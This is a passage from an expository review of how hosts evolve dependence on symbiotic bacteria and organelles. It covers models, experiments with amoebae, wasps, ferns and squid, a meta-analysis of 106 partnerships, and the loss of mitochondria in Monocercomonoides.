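- *m* is the chance that a host picks up a symbiont from another host in a given generation.

Selection is more reliable when there are more competitors and larger differences between them. If symbionts never move between hosts, *m* is zero and the condition is *Nα* > *βK*. With 1,000 symbionts per host and *α* equal to *β*, there must be more than 1,000 hosts. If a selfish mutation helps the symbiont ten times as much as it harms the host, there must be more than 10,000. Movement between hosts raises the threshold. With *α* equal to *β*, the threshold is 5,000 hosts when *m* is 0.4, and no number of hosts is enough once *m* reaches 0.5.

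The model assumes that neither partner can live alone, so it cannot explain how dependence begins, but it can show who gains from the partnership. In many runs where symbionts moved between hosts, each partner evolved to take more from the other. These changes often cancelled out, leaving the host no fitter than before.

Evidence that long-established symbionts such as *Buchnera* are selfish is indirect. Aphids and grain weevils confine their symbionts with small proteins that resemble the ones insects use against pathogens, and tsetse flies also regulate a symbiont with parts of their immune system. A host might need such controls if the bacteria tended to multiply at the host's expense, but it might also need to adjust the number of cooperative bacteria to its food supply or stage of growth. Bennett and Moran know of no insect that selectively punishes unproductive symbionts, though they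 speculate that aphids may do so when they lose bacteriocytes with age.

Hosts could also limit selfishness among symbionts by passing only a few bacteria to each egg, which leaves less variation for selection within the host to act on. But this also strengthens genetic drift, which may make the symbionts' genomes decay faster.

### Dependence on a symbiont that did not help

Jeon's amoebae came to need a bacterium that had at first killed many of them. In 1972 Jeon tested this dependence by transplanting nuclei. A nucleus from an infected amoeba, placed in the cell body of an uninfected one, could form a living cell only if live bacteria were also present. The nucleus had therefore come to need the bacteria, and moving it to an uninfected cell body did not remove that need. The bacteria could still live in other strains of amoeba, so they depended less on their particular host than it did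 on them.

In later infections, amoebae became dependent on the bacterium after about 200 generations, or roughly 18 months. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, reports that repeating the experiment gave the same result. The dependence arose at least partly because infection suppressed the amoeba's own enzyme for making S-adenosylmethionine, a compound that cells need for many reactions. The amoeba then had to rely on the bacterium's enzyme.

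In 2001, Franck Dedeine and colleagues used antibiotics to remove *Wolbachia* bacteria from the wasp *Asobara tabida* and discovered that it could not make eggs without them. The antibiotic itself probably wasn't the cause, because a related wasp that has no *Wolbachia* still made eggs after the same treatment. *Asobara tabida* naturally carries three strains of *Wolbachia*, and *Wolbachia Interferes with Ferritin Expression and Iron Metabolism in Insects* reports that it needs only one of them to make eggs. A milder treatment removed the other two, and the resulting line bred for about 100 generations without more antibiotics.

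The degree of dependence varies within the species. According to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, females from a French population make no eggs once they lose their bacteria, while females from a Canadian population make a few that fail to develop. This suggests that dependence evolved fairly recently or is still evolving.

The dependence of *Asobara* wasps on *Wolbachia* may have begun with changes in cell death. Insects normally destroy some cells while they make eggs, but in *Asobara* females without *Wolbachia*, far more cells die than usual. The bacterium may suppress cell death, which protects the cells it lives in, and the wasp may have evolved a stronger tendency to cell death to compensate. Without the bacterium, that tendency would destroy the eggs. Alternatively, the wasp may have lost a means of controlling cell death that *Wolbachia*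 made unnecessary.

Sullivan finds the same pattern in the development of other animals. Embryos of the leafhopper *Euscelis plebejus* inherit a ball of bacteria. Removing it leaves them without abdominal segments, and removing part of it causes a partial loss of segments. In certain parasitic worms, embryos without *Wolbachia* do not form a normal head-to-tail axis. Insects had segments and worms had heads and tails long before they acquired these bacteria, so the dependence must have evolved later.

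That argument is good for segments and body axes, but it does not show that the bacteria were useless at first. Leafhoppers could have gained nutrients from the bacteria from the beginning and later come to need the bacteria to form segments. The amoebae are better evidence that dependence can start with harm, because Jeon saw the infection harm them at first.

For most partnerships, nobody can know whether the symbiont helped or harmed its host at first. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, warn against inferring from today's cooperation between cells and mitochondria that the first encounter benefited both. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, say that newly acquired endosymbionts of insects and their relatives tend to be parasitic. They add that researchers often assume harm to the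 host without demonstrating it, so a harmful start may be less common than it seems.

Some symbionts may become necessary by poisoning hosts that lose them. Many bacterial plasmids carry one gene for a toxin and another for its antidote, which breaks down faster than the toxin. A cell that loses the plasmid can make no more of either, and the remaining toxin kills it. *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont* reports that the single-celled organism *Bodo saltans* depends on a bacterium with several likely pairs of such genes. Poisoning could explain this dependence, but the presence of the genes doesn't prove it.

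Bennett and Moran say that irreversible mutual dependence requires a symbiont that benefits its host, because hosts would not otherwise adapt to support it. Evidence from the amoebae suggests that the symbiont need not be beneficial at first. Once a host cannot survive without its bacterium, any mutation that keeps the bacterium working helps the host, regardless of how the bacterium first affected it.

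### Constructive neutral evolution

Dependence can also grow through changes that neither help nor harm the host when they occur. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus named this process constructive neutral evolution in 1999. Stoltzfus was explaining complicated molecular machinery inside cells, but the reasoning also applies to symbiosis.

If a bacterium living in a host leaks enough of an essential vitamin for both of them, the host's own gene for making that vitamin no longer affects its fitness.

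| Host's gene for the vitamin | Fitness with the bacterium | Fitness without it |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Broken | 1.0 | 0 |

While every host has the bacterium, a host with a broken gene is as fit as one with a working gene, so the broken gene can spread to the whole population by drift. Once it has, any host that loses the bacterium dies. Selection then favours keeping the bacterium, although the need for it arose by drift alone.

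Animals can come to depend on nutrients in their food in a similar way. Humans, guinea pigs and some bats cannot make vitamin C, although their ancestors could. The loss was harmless because their diet contained plenty of the vitamin, but humans get scurvy without it.

The change works as a ratchet only if genes are easier to lose than to repair. Perhaps 500 mutations could break a gene, while only one would repair a given break. Even if the gene is repaired, it gives the host no advantage while the bacterium is present, so selection does not help it spread. Recovery is still possible, and some bats and birds seem to have regained the ability to make vitamin C.

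This can happen quickly by evolutionary standards. Population size cancels out of the calculation, as it did for new insertions of mitochondrial DNA. If one gene copy in a million breaks each generation and the bacterium masks the loss of 20 such genes, the host will lose one of them about every 50,000 generations. For an insect with ten generations a year, that is one gene every 5,000 years, and *Buchnera* has lived in aphids for 150 million years.

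A harmful symbiont can start a similar process. Sullivan suggests that a bacterium might interfere slightly with an important host enzyme. If the host cannot get rid of the bacterium, selection favours mutations that make the enzyme work well in its presence. The altered enzyme may then work badly without the bacterium, leaving the host dependent on it. This process is not neutral throughout, because the mutations benefit the host when they occur, but they only restore the function that the bacterium had impaired.

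### The Black Queen hypothesis

Breaking a gene could also be an advantage. In 2012, Jeffrey Morris and colleagues proposed the Black Queen hypothesis, that microbes often lose a function that uses a lot of resources because their neighbours perform it for them. The name refers to the queen of spades in the card game hearts, which players usually try to avoid taking.

The main example was hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells in the sea. A microbe that breaks it down also cleans the water for the cells around it. A neighbour can then lose its own gene for breaking down peroxide, save the resources that the gene used, and grow slightly faster. The losses spread until the microbes that still have the gene remove just enough peroxide for the whole community. Losing the gene then no longer benefits a cell, because the harm from the extra peroxide cancels out the saving. The microbes that lost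 the gene now depend on those that kept it.

In the vitamin example, a Black Queen loss would give a host with the broken gene a fitness of perhaps 1.001 instead of 1.0 while the bacterium is present, but still zero without the bacterium. Both processes therefore lead to the same dependence, and differ only in whether losing the gene helped the host at the time.

Such a saving matters more in larger populations. In a population of a million microbes, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent is about 2,000 times as likely to spread to every member as a neutral one. In a population of 100, it is only about 10 per cent more likely to do so, and its fate depends almost entirely on chance. The Black Queen hypothesis should therefore best explain gene losses in free-living microbes with huge populations. It is a weaker explanation for losses in inherited symbionts, whose effective populations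 are small, or in animals, where one gene among many thousands usually uses only a tiny share of the organism's resources.

An experiment with *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism that keeps green algae inside it, also counts against the idea that dependence is an advantage. *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* compared pairings that ranged from fully independent partners to partners that could not live apart. The independent pairs grew faster, and the one host strain that could not survive without algae grew slowest. If dependent partners had saved resources by losing functions, they should have grown at least as well together as independent ones. The strains may have differed in other ways that affected growth, so the experiment does not rule out such a saving.

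### Luck and selection among hosts

In "Survival of the luckiest", their introduction to the papers from the 2014 Irvine colloquium, Patrick Keeling, John McCutcheon and Ford Doolittle argued that a permanent symbiosis need not have been better than the many that failed. Most bacteria that get into a cell probably die there or kill it. In a few cases the partners stay together long enough for an irreversible change, such as the loss of an essential gene or its transfer to the nucleus. The permanent symbioses biologists see today are the ones in which such a change happened before the partnership ended.

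Suppose that a partnership has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking up in each generation, and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a change that makes it permanent. It will become permanent about 2 per cent of the time. If the partners benefit each other and break up only a tenth as often, the figure rises to about 17 per cent, because the change has more time to occur. But if harmful or useless partnerships start far more often than helpful ones, many of the partnerships that become permanent will still have started out harmful or useless.

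After that, chance plays a smaller role, because selection among hosts removes symbionts that have decayed too far. *Buchnera* has kept the genes for making the essential amino acids that aphids need, and the symbionts of feather lice have kept those for making B vitamins. *Buchnera* also has extra copies of some of its amino acid genes on plasmids, which Bennett and Moran regard as an adaptation for supplying the host.

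This is a fair reply to the idea that symbionts decay until the partnership collapses, but it does not refute the case for luck, which concerns how partnerships become permanent. It is also hard to judge how well selection among hosts limits decay, because the lineages in which it failed are extinct. The same selection can preserve a partnership after its original benefit is gone. Oborník points out that cells often keep an organelle after losing the function that made it beneficial, because by then they need it for something else.

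### Observations that separate the accounts

All these processes end with a host that dies or fails to breed without its symbiont, so removing the symbiont cannot show which of them occurred. The processes differ in the order of events and in how each change affected fitness while the symbiont was present.

| Account | Order of events | Effect of the change while the symbiont is present |
|---|---|---|
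| Rabbit hole | The symbiont loses a function, then the host compensates | The host's compensation raises its fitness |
| Constructive neutral evolution | One partner can already perform a function, then the other loses it | The loss has no effect |
| Black Queen hypothesis | One partner already performs a function, then the other loses it | The loss raises the fitness of the partner that dropped the function |
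| Poisoning | The symbiont brings a toxin and its antidote | The host need not change at all |

Family trees can show whether a symbiont lost a gene before or after its host gained a replacement. If some species have a symbiont that has lost the gene and a host with no replacement, the loss probably came first. If some hosts have a replacement while their symbionts still have a working gene, the replacement probably came first. Mealybugs partly fit the second pattern. Filip Husnik and McCutcheon reported in 2016 that these insects had kept genes from other bacteria while replacing the symbiont inside *Tremblaya* several times. Some of these genes were therefore already in place when the latest symbionts arrived, so those symbionts could lose their own versions without harm. The weevils' protein ColA may be a similar case, since it probably controlled earlier symbionts too. The rabbit hole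 may still describe how the first of these host genes became useful, but later symbionts seem to have entered hosts that could already support them.

To find out whether losing a gene was neutral or advantageous, researchers would have to compete hosts that differ only in that gene and all carry the symbiont. This is practical for microbes, which grow quickly and in large numbers, but in aphids an advantage of 0.1 per cent would be very hard to detect. Even a clear result would apply only to modern hosts, and the gene may have been more or less of a burden when their ancestors lost it.

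Replacing what a lost symbiont supplied can show why the host depends on it. A host that has only lost the ability to make a nutrient should recover when it gets that nutrient in its food. Aphids without *Buchnera* do not recover this way. If the host depends on the symbiont for protection from a toxin, the antidote alone should save it.

The best evidence would come from starting new partnerships and removing the symbiont at intervals, with frozen or separately maintained ancestors for comparison. Researchers could then see when hosts began to need the symbiont and which mutations had occurred by then. Jeon's work with amoebae came close to this, but it began decades before whole-genome sequencing was cheap.

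## Which partnerships become obligate

Comparing many experiments that remove a symbiont can show which kinds of partnership involve the most dependence. Single cases conflict. Each generation of the giant tubeworm *Riftia* takes up its bacteria from the sea and cannot live without them. Aphids inherit the bacterium *Regiella insecticola* from their mothers but do about as well without it.

### 106 partnerships compared

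In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (2017), Fisher, Henry and colleagues looked for a general pattern across experiments in which researchers had removed bacteria from hosts and measured how the hosts did. Their data cover 106 partnerships between 89 host species and 58 bacteria, with 378 measurements from 84 studies. Insects are over-represented, but the hosts also include plants, fungi, molluscs, arachnids and worms. They excluded bacteria that manipulate their hosts' reproduction without any known benefit to the host.

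They measured dependence as the percentage of fitness that a host loses along with its symbiont:

100 × (fitness with symbiont − fitness without) / fitness with symbiont.

The score is the percentage by which a host does worse when its bacteria are removed, so a host that has 80 young with them and 20 without them scores 75 per cent. Some studies measured the number of young, and others measured size, survival, speed of development or resistance to disease. The score combines the symbiont's benefit with the host's evolved dependence, because both contribute to the loss when the symbiont is removed.

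Related species are not independent pieces of evidence. If one ancestral aphid came to need an inherited bacterium, twenty of its descendant species may need it too, but the dependence evolved only once. Fisher and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounts for the resemblance between close relatives. They ran it once with a family tree of the hosts and once with a tree of the symbionts.

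| Symbionts removed | Average loss of host fitness |
|---|---|
| Inherited from a parent | 52% |
| Acquired from the environment or unrelated hosts | 21% |
| Nutritional | 43% |
| Defensive | 28% |
| Inherited and nutritional | 61% |
| Inherited and defensive | About 20% |
| Acquired and nutritional | 19% |

Hosts lost the most when their symbionts were inherited and provided nutrition. On average, nutritional symbionts acquired from the environment mattered no more to their hosts than inherited defensive ones.

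These averages are less certain than they look. After the correction for ancestry, the estimated gap between inherited and acquired symbionts was 37 or 39 percentage points, depending on the tree used. But the 95 per cent credible intervals, which under the model have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true gap, ran from about 68 points in one direction to 8 or 9 in the other, so they included zero. Fisher and colleagues had said they would call a result significant only if its interval excluded zero and it passed a second test, but their main results for transmission and function passed only the second test.

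Two further analyses of transmission did pass both tests. One used only counts of young and included the host phylogeny. The other moved two bacteria that may come from both parents, including the earthworm symbiont *Verminephrobacter*, into the acquired group. The effect of transmission is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The evidence for an effect of function is weaker, since the published plot has only seven defensive partnerships. Defensive symbionts also help only when enemies are present, so their measured value depends on how many enemies the experimenter introduces.

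Inherited symbionts clearly had smaller genomes than acquired ones. Fisher and colleagues also report that hosts depended more on inherited symbionts with smaller genomes, and that acquired symbionts showed no such pattern. The evidence for this second finding is only suggestive, because the plots include 12 inherited and 10 acquired symbionts, the intervals for both slopes include zero, and the difference between the slopes was not significant. The two slopes are also assigned to opposite groups in the text and the figure caption.

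The team found no link between dependence and the age of a partnership in the 54 cases with a known age. Hosts were also not significantly more dependent on bacteria inside their cells than on bacteria outside them. Some of the most dependent hosts are probably missing from the data, because researchers often cannot remove bacteria from host cells.

### What the correlation leaves open

Vertical transmission could increase a host's dependence on its symbiont in two ways. It ties the symbiont's reproduction to the host's, so selection should favour more helpful symbionts. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* describes this as the usual explanation for why some symbionts benefit their hosts more than others. Inheritance also gives every generation the same partner, so hosts can lose abilities that the partner makes unnecessary. Both processes increase the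 host's loss if the symbiont is removed, the first by raising the benefit it provides and the second by raising evolved dependence.

Dependence could also lead to vertical transmission, because a host that already dies without its bacterium gains a great deal from a reliable way to pass it on. Another factor, such as a poor diet, could favour both. Fisher and colleagues accept that their comparison does not demonstrate causation. They point to experiments in which limiting the movement of partners made them more cooperative, but greater cooperation is not the same as greater dependence.

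Some evidence suggests that insects acquired their symbiotic bacteria before they moved to foods they could not live on without the bacteria. In *Symbioses shape feeding niches and diversification across insects*, Cornwallis, van 't Padje and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the diets of ancestral insects from data on 402 living families. They found little sign that insects were short of vitamins B5 and B9 before they acquired obligate symbionts. Lineages that had acquired them then shifted to B5-poor diets 30 times as often as other lineages.

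That order is plausible, but the study often had to infer dependence from signs such as special cells for housing bacteria. It also analyzed insects at the family level and found at least 16 origins of obligate symbiosis, while *Symbiont-Derived Key Innovations Across the Diversity and Diets of Herbivorous Insects* (2026) counts 44. The order may have differed in some of the origins that the family-level analysis missed.

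All of this concerns the host. *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness* pooled 20 measurements comparing symbiont fitness with and without hosts and found no significant difference. With so few measurements, the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

### A model of two organisms merging

Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, modelled how two independent organisms might turn into one that reproduces as a unit. The model has free-living hosts (*H*), free-living symbionts (*S*) and pairs (*P*), each pair being a host with a symbiont inside it. The number of pairs changes at the rate

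*gP*(1 − *P*/*K*ₚ) + *aHS* − *dP*.

The first term is the reproduction of pairs, which slows as their number approaches *K*ₚ, the number their environment can support. The second is the formation of new pairs when hosts and symbionts meet, and the third is the separation of pairs. Free-living hosts and symbionts have similar equations, in which they lose individuals when pairs form and regain them when pairs separate.

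Four traits evolve, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Obligacy (*q*ₕ for the host, *q*ₛ for the symbiont) is how far a partner has given up growing alone in favour of growing in a pair. Adhesion (*c*ₕ and *c*ₛ) is how strongly a partner keeps the pair together and reproduces in step with the other. These traits set the rates in the model:

- free-living hosts grow at *r*ₕ(1 − *q*ₕ), and free-living symbionts at *r*ₛ(1 − *q*ₛ);
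- pairs grow at *g* = *r*ₚ*q*ₕ*q*ₛ*c*ₕ*c*ₛ;
- pairs separate at *d* = *d*₀(1 − *c*ₕ*c*ₛ).

*r*ₕ, *r*ₛ, *r*ₚ and *d*₀ are the maximum rates. Mutual dependence is *q*ₕ*q*ₛ, synchronised reproduction is *c*ₕ*c*ₛ, and a complete merger requires both to equal 1. If both obligacies are 0.8 and both adhesions are 0.5, mutual dependence is 0.64 and synchronised reproduction is 0.25. Each partner grows alone at 20 per cent of its maximum rate, while pairs grow at 16 per cent of their maximum rate and separate at 75 per cent of theirs.

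Athreya and colleagues introduced rare mutants with slightly different traits into a model and calculated whether the mutants would spread. When only obligacy could evolve, the symbiont always became fully dependent first. The model assumes that symbionts are more numerous and grow faster than hosts, so more mutants arise among them. The host's later evolution depended on births and deaths inside the pairs.

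| Inside a pair | Symbiont | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Neither partner dies or reproduces separately | Becomes fully dependent | Stops at partial dependence |
| One partner can die and leave the other free | Becomes fully dependent, if both start dependent enough | Becomes fully dependent too |
| Either partner can have free-living young | Becomes fully dependent | Becomes more dependent, then returns to full independence |

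In the first case, the host stops evolving greater dependence once free-living symbionts no longer reproduce, because more and less dependent hosts then leave equally many descendants. In the third, free-living young still have to grow alone, so selection maintains that ability in the host.

Dependence may also never begin. Athreya and colleagues suggest that it will grow if the environment can support enough pairs, specifically if

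*K*ₚ > *aK*ₕ*K*ₛ/*d*,

where *K*ₕ and *K*ₛ are the numbers of free-living hosts and symbionts it can support. With their values of 100 hosts, 200 symbionts, *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 50, the threshold is 40 pairs. Dependence did not evolve in simulations with room for 10 pairs, but it did with room for 50 or 500. Raising the pairs' maximum growth rate from 1 to 40 made no difference. On this account, two partners are more likely to merge if together they can live somewhere that supports large numbers of them, as sap-feeding insects and their bacteria do.

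Synchronised reproduction tends to stop short of its maximum. Staying together helps at first because pairs reproduce faster, but pairs that separate replenish the free-living populations. Beyond some point, losing that supply outweighs the gain from faster reproduction. With room for only 50 pairs, neither partner reached full adhesion.

When all four traits evolved together, mutual dependence grew faster than synchronised reproduction. Greater obligacy directly changes how a partner grows alone, while greater adhesion has little effect until the other partner also has some. The result held for other parameter values and when the partners' contributions were added instead of multiplied. It applies only to the early stages, because Athreya and colleagues removed the limit on the number of pairs for this analysis.

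They compared this prediction with ten real cases and concluded that the data could neither confirm nor refute it. In *Riftia*, the host depends strongly on its symbiont but the two do not reproduce jointly, which fits the prediction. Aphids and *Regiella* are closer to the opposite, with inheritance but little dependence. Aphids and *Buchnera* have both, but their present state does not show which came first. Fisher and colleagues' averages are no better a test, because they also describe partnerships at a single point in time.

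The prediction that the symbiont becomes dependent first holds for some partnerships but not others. It fits the nitrogen-fixing UCYN-A, whose host can live without it in the laboratory. It does not fit the tubeworm *Riftia*, whose bacteria still have a free-living stage, or Jeon's amoebae, which needed their bacteria more than the bacteria needed them. The prediction assumes that symbionts evolve faster than their hosts, but a large symbiont population does not guarantee this if most of its members live outside hosts, where selection preserves the ability to live alone.

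### A fern that keeps its partner and a squid that finds a new one

*Azolla* is a small fern that floats on ponds and rice paddies. A cavity in each leaf holds cyanobacteria that fix nitrogen. Büyüktaş, Lorberg and de Vries (2025), in *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis*, trace the partnership to the last common ancestor of all *Azolla* species, which lived 60 to 100 million years ago. They know of no lineage that has lost its cyanobacterium for good, and consider this degree of permanence unique among land plants.

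The fern passes on its cyanobacteria however it reproduces. A colony at the tip of each shoot supplies every new leaf, so a piece that breaks off and grows into a new plant already has them. In sexual reproduction, hairs on the plant guide some cyanobacteria into its spore capsules. The cyanobacteria in the male capsules are lost, but those in the female capsules become dormant, and the young fern picks them up when its first leaf pushes through the membrane between it and them.

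Ferns treated with antibiotics to kill their cyanobacteria die unless they receive nitrogen, and even then they show signs of stress. The cyanobacterium has many broken genes and apparently cannot grow alone. Researchers have tried and failed to put cyanobacteria back into treated ferns. A fern without its partner might therefore survive for a time in nitrogen-rich water, but it would have no known way to get the partner back.

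A partnership can become obligate while the symbiont lives outside its host's cells. This happened with the fern *Azolla* and its cyanobacterium, none of whose genes are known to have moved to the fern's nucleus. It also happened with tortoise beetles and the bacterium *Stammera capleta*, which passes to the beetles' young in small spheres attached to the eggs. *Fidelity in co-diversified symbiosis* (Pons, García-Lozano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bacterium's genome has shrunk to about 250,000 letters.

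Büyüktaş and colleagues suggest that partners must coordinate their responses to stress before they can become permanently dependent. *Azolla* shows early signs of such coordination. Salicylic acid, a plant defence hormone, increases the number of cyanobacteria, and one *Azolla* species can restock its leaves with cyanobacteria after cold has emptied them. But this coordination could have evolved after the partners became dependent, when the failure of either would have killed both.

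The Hawaiian bobtail squid hatches without its luminous bacterium, *Vibrio fischeri*, and collects it from seawater within hours. *Divining the Essence of Symbiosis* (McFall-Ngai, 2014) describes how the bacteria gather in mucus on the squid's light organ and move inside, where only one or two cells get through a narrow passage and multiply. The squid expels about 90 per cent of the bacteria in the organ every dawn. Mutant bacteria that produce no light disappear from the organ within days.

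The squid can therefore replace a bad partner, while *Azolla* keeps cyanobacteria that differ in how well they fix nitrogen and seems to have no way to punish poor fixers. *Vibrio fischeri* must also survive in seawater to reach a new host, so selection preserves the genes it needs there.

Researchers can rear either partner alone. *Persistent symbiont colonization leads to a maturation of hemocyte response* reports that squid raised without the bacterium reached normal adult size and sexual maturity. But the tanks had no predators, and squid probably use the bacterium's light to hide their silhouettes from predators below. Losing the bacterium could therefore still harm squid in the sea.

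When each generation of hosts acquires its symbionts anew, the symbionts are more likely than the hosts to remain independent. The tubeworm *Riftia* also gets its bacteria from the sea, but it relies on them for food.

### Conditions for permanence

The ratings below are for the strictest kind of permanence, in which both partners are obligate and neither lineage could realistically return to independence. Several ratings are judgements based on only a few cases.

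1. **Joint inheritance: helpful.** Mitochondria, plastids, *Buchnera* and *Azolla*'s cyanobacterium all pass from parent to offspring. But fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them depend heavily on each other without reproducing as a unit, as Athreya and colleagues point out. Inheritance is probably necessary for the most extreme genome loss, because a bacterium that has to survive outside its host must keep the genes for doing so.

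2. **Constant presence: necessary.** If a partner is often missing, individuals that cannot live alone die, and selection preserves independence. The same applies if the partner is present but only sometimes useful. Of 13 defensive endosymbionts that Cornwallis and colleagues identified in insects, they found only one on which a host had become fully dependent, in the Asian citrus psyllid. Attacks by natural enemies probably vary too much between generations. A partner can be constantly available without inheritance, as *Riftia*'s bacteria are.

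3. **Loss with no route to recovery: necessary.** Dependence ends if the lost ability returns. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, distinguish the slow decay of unused genes from mutations that help a symbiont inside its host but harm it outside. In one experiment, a single mutation of the second kind was enough to turn the gut bacterium *E. coli* into a beneficial symbiont of stinkbugs. Another mutation might reverse such a change, but none could restore the hundreds of genes that *Buchnera* has lost.

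4. **Compensation by the other partner: helpful.** It lets a symbiont lose more functions without killing its host, as in mealybugs, but dependence can also grow without it, through constructive neutral evolution.

5. **Transfer of control over reproduction: uncertain.** Mitochondria and plastids cannot divide without proteins from their hosts, and some younger organelles also divide in step with the host cell. *Azolla* steers its cyanobacteria into its spore capsules, but researchers do not know how far it controls their division. In Athreya and colleagues' model, dependence grows before reproduction is fully synchronised. Control may do more to keep an obligate partnership working than to make it obligate.

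6. **No substitute supplier: necessary.** Cornwallis and colleagues found that insects whose diets were rich in vitamins B5 and B9 were more likely to lose their obligate symbionts. Another microbe can also be a substitute. Cai, Moriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs*, gave young stinkbugs different bacteria. About 57 per cent reached adulthood with *E. coli* that had evolved in stinkbugs, compared with 72 per cent with their native symbiont and 4 per cent with ordinary *E. coli*. Females with the evolved strain laid fewer than 100 eggs in 30 days, against about 300 with the native symbiont, so it was a poor substitute.

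7. **Many generations: helpful.** More time allows more genes to decay, but Fisher and colleagues found no link between a partnership's age and the host's dependence. Jeon's amoebae came to need their bacteria in about 200 generations, while aphids can still do without *Regiella* despite inheriting it.

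## Cases in which dependence ended

A few lineages have lost a mitochondrion, a plastid or an inherited bacterium that their ancestors could not live without. These lineages are the best test of whether dependence is irreversible in the strong sense, meaning that a dependent lineage can never evolve independence.

### A cell without mitochondria

In the 1980s some biologists believed that several single-celled organisms from low-oxygen environments, including the gut parasite *Giardia*, came from lineages that had never had mitochondria. Researchers later found small double-membraned organelles in all of these organisms and identified them by their proteins as shrunken mitochondria. Most biologists then concluded that every complex cell has and needs some form of mitochondrion.

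Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, reported an exception. *Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals. Microscopists had never seen a mitochondrion in it, but they had overlooked the ones in *Giardia* too. The team therefore sequenced its genome and searched for the genes that a mitochondrion would need:

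- genes that mitochondrial genomes usually contain;
- genes for the channels and chaperones that bring proteins into mitochondria;
- genes for the proteins that carry ATP and other compounds across the membranes;
- genes for making cardiolipin, a lipid typical of membranes that produce energy;
- genes for the pathway with which mitochondria build iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need in order to work.

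They found none of these. A broader search against a database of known mitochondrial proteins gave 76 candidates, and a search for targeting signals gave 107. Many of the 76 clearly had other functions, such as packaging DNA in the nucleus. Sequences that look like targeting signals arise by chance. Only three proteins appeared on both lists. The same database search always found at least a few unmistakable mitochondrial proteins in *Giardia* and other organisms with shrunken mitochondria.

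The genome contained 77 of 78 standard families of ribosomal proteins, so it was nearly complete, and gaps in the sequence are unlikely to explain the missing genes. The genes could also have changed too much for anyone to recognise them, but Karnkowska and colleagues found plenty of genes for the Golgi apparatus, which nobody had seen in this organism either. They accept that the cell could have a mitochondrion in which every familiar protein has been replaced, but no available method could identify such an organelle as a mitochondrion.

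In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) got the same result for two more oxymonads, the group to which *Monocercomonoides* belongs. Their methods did detect mitochondrial proteins, including nearly all the import proteins already known, in *Paratrimastix*, a free-living relative with a shrunken mitochondrion. They conclude that the loss happened at least 100 million years ago, before the three oxymonads separated. Biologists have not conclusively found a mitochondrion in any of the roughly 140 described oxymonad species. These three lineages have therefore survived without mitochondria for a long time, and the whole group probably lacks them.

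### Why the order mattered

*Monocercomonoides* no longer needed a mitochondrion for energy. Its ancestors had adapted to low oxygen, and it makes its ATP in the cytosol by breaking down sugar and probably the amino acid arginine.

Iron-sulphur clusters were a bigger obstacle. Every cell needs them for certain proteins, including some that copy and repair DNA. In most complex cells, mitochondria start making the clusters with a set of proteins called the ISC pathway. A second set of proteins finishes the clusters used by the rest of the cell, but it needs a sulphur compound from the mitochondrion. A cell that gets no energy from its mitochondria can therefore still die if it loses them.

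*Monocercomonoides* has the second set of proteins but not the ISC pathway. The team instead found genes for the SUF pathway, which builds iron-sulphur clusters in many bacteria and in plastids. Two of these genes contained introns of the kind found in complex cells, and fluorescent probes located SUF genes in the *Monocercomonoides* nucleus. This is evidence that the genes were not contamination from the bacteria that grow alongside *Monocercomonoides* in the laboratory. To find out where the proteins work, the researchers put SUF genes into yeast and the single-celled organism *Trichomonas*. The proteins stayed in the main body of the cell and did not enter the mitochondria of yeast or the similar organelles of *Trichomonas*.

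*Paratrimastix* also has the SUF pathway and no ISC pathway, but it still has a shrunken mitochondrion. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* reports parts of the SUF pathway in six more close relatives. The simplest explanation is that a common ancestor acquired the SUF genes from bacteria and then lost the ISC pathway. The mitochondrion disappeared later, and only in the line that led to the oxymonads.

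Losing the ISC pathway before gaining the SUF pathway would have been fatal. The cell must therefore have had both ways of making the clusters for a time, when it could have lost either one, just as a gene moving to the nucleus passes through a stage with two working copies. The SUF genes must have spread by chance or because they were useful straight away, since natural selection could not have favoured them for eventually making the mitochondrion unnecessary. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, mention a proposal that in complex cells the SUF pathway helps to repair iron-sulphur proteins damaged by oxygen.

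*Paratrimastix* also shows that replacing the ISC pathway was not enough for the mitochondrion to be lost. Its mitochondrion still seems to have one essential function, supplying small carbon groups for a cycle that regenerates the amino acid methionine. Oxymonads have lost that cycle. Novák and colleagues suggest that moving into animal guts may have let them do without it, which would have removed the last need for the organelle. This is plausible, but the move into guts, the loss of the cycle and the loss of the mitochondrion all happened on the same branch of the family tree, so their order is unknown.

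### Mitochondria that kept a function

Other organisms have come close to losing their mitochondria. The table, based on Karnkowska and Hampl and on Novák and colleagues, compares how four of them and *Monocercomonoides* make iron-sulphur clusters.

| Organism | Pathway for iron-sulphur clusters | Where it works | What is left of the mitochondrion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Giardia* | The original ISC pathway | In the organelle | An organelle that makes no ATP |
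| *Pygsuia* | SUF, acquired from archaea | In the organelle | An organelle that still houses the pathway |
| *Entamoeba histolytica* | NIF, acquired from bacteria | Probably in the main body of the cell | An organelle probably needed for forming cysts |
| *Paratrimastix* | SUF, acquired from bacteria | In the main body of the cell | An organelle that supports the methionine cycle |
| *Monocercomonoides* | SUF, acquired from bacteria | In the main body of the cell | Nothing |

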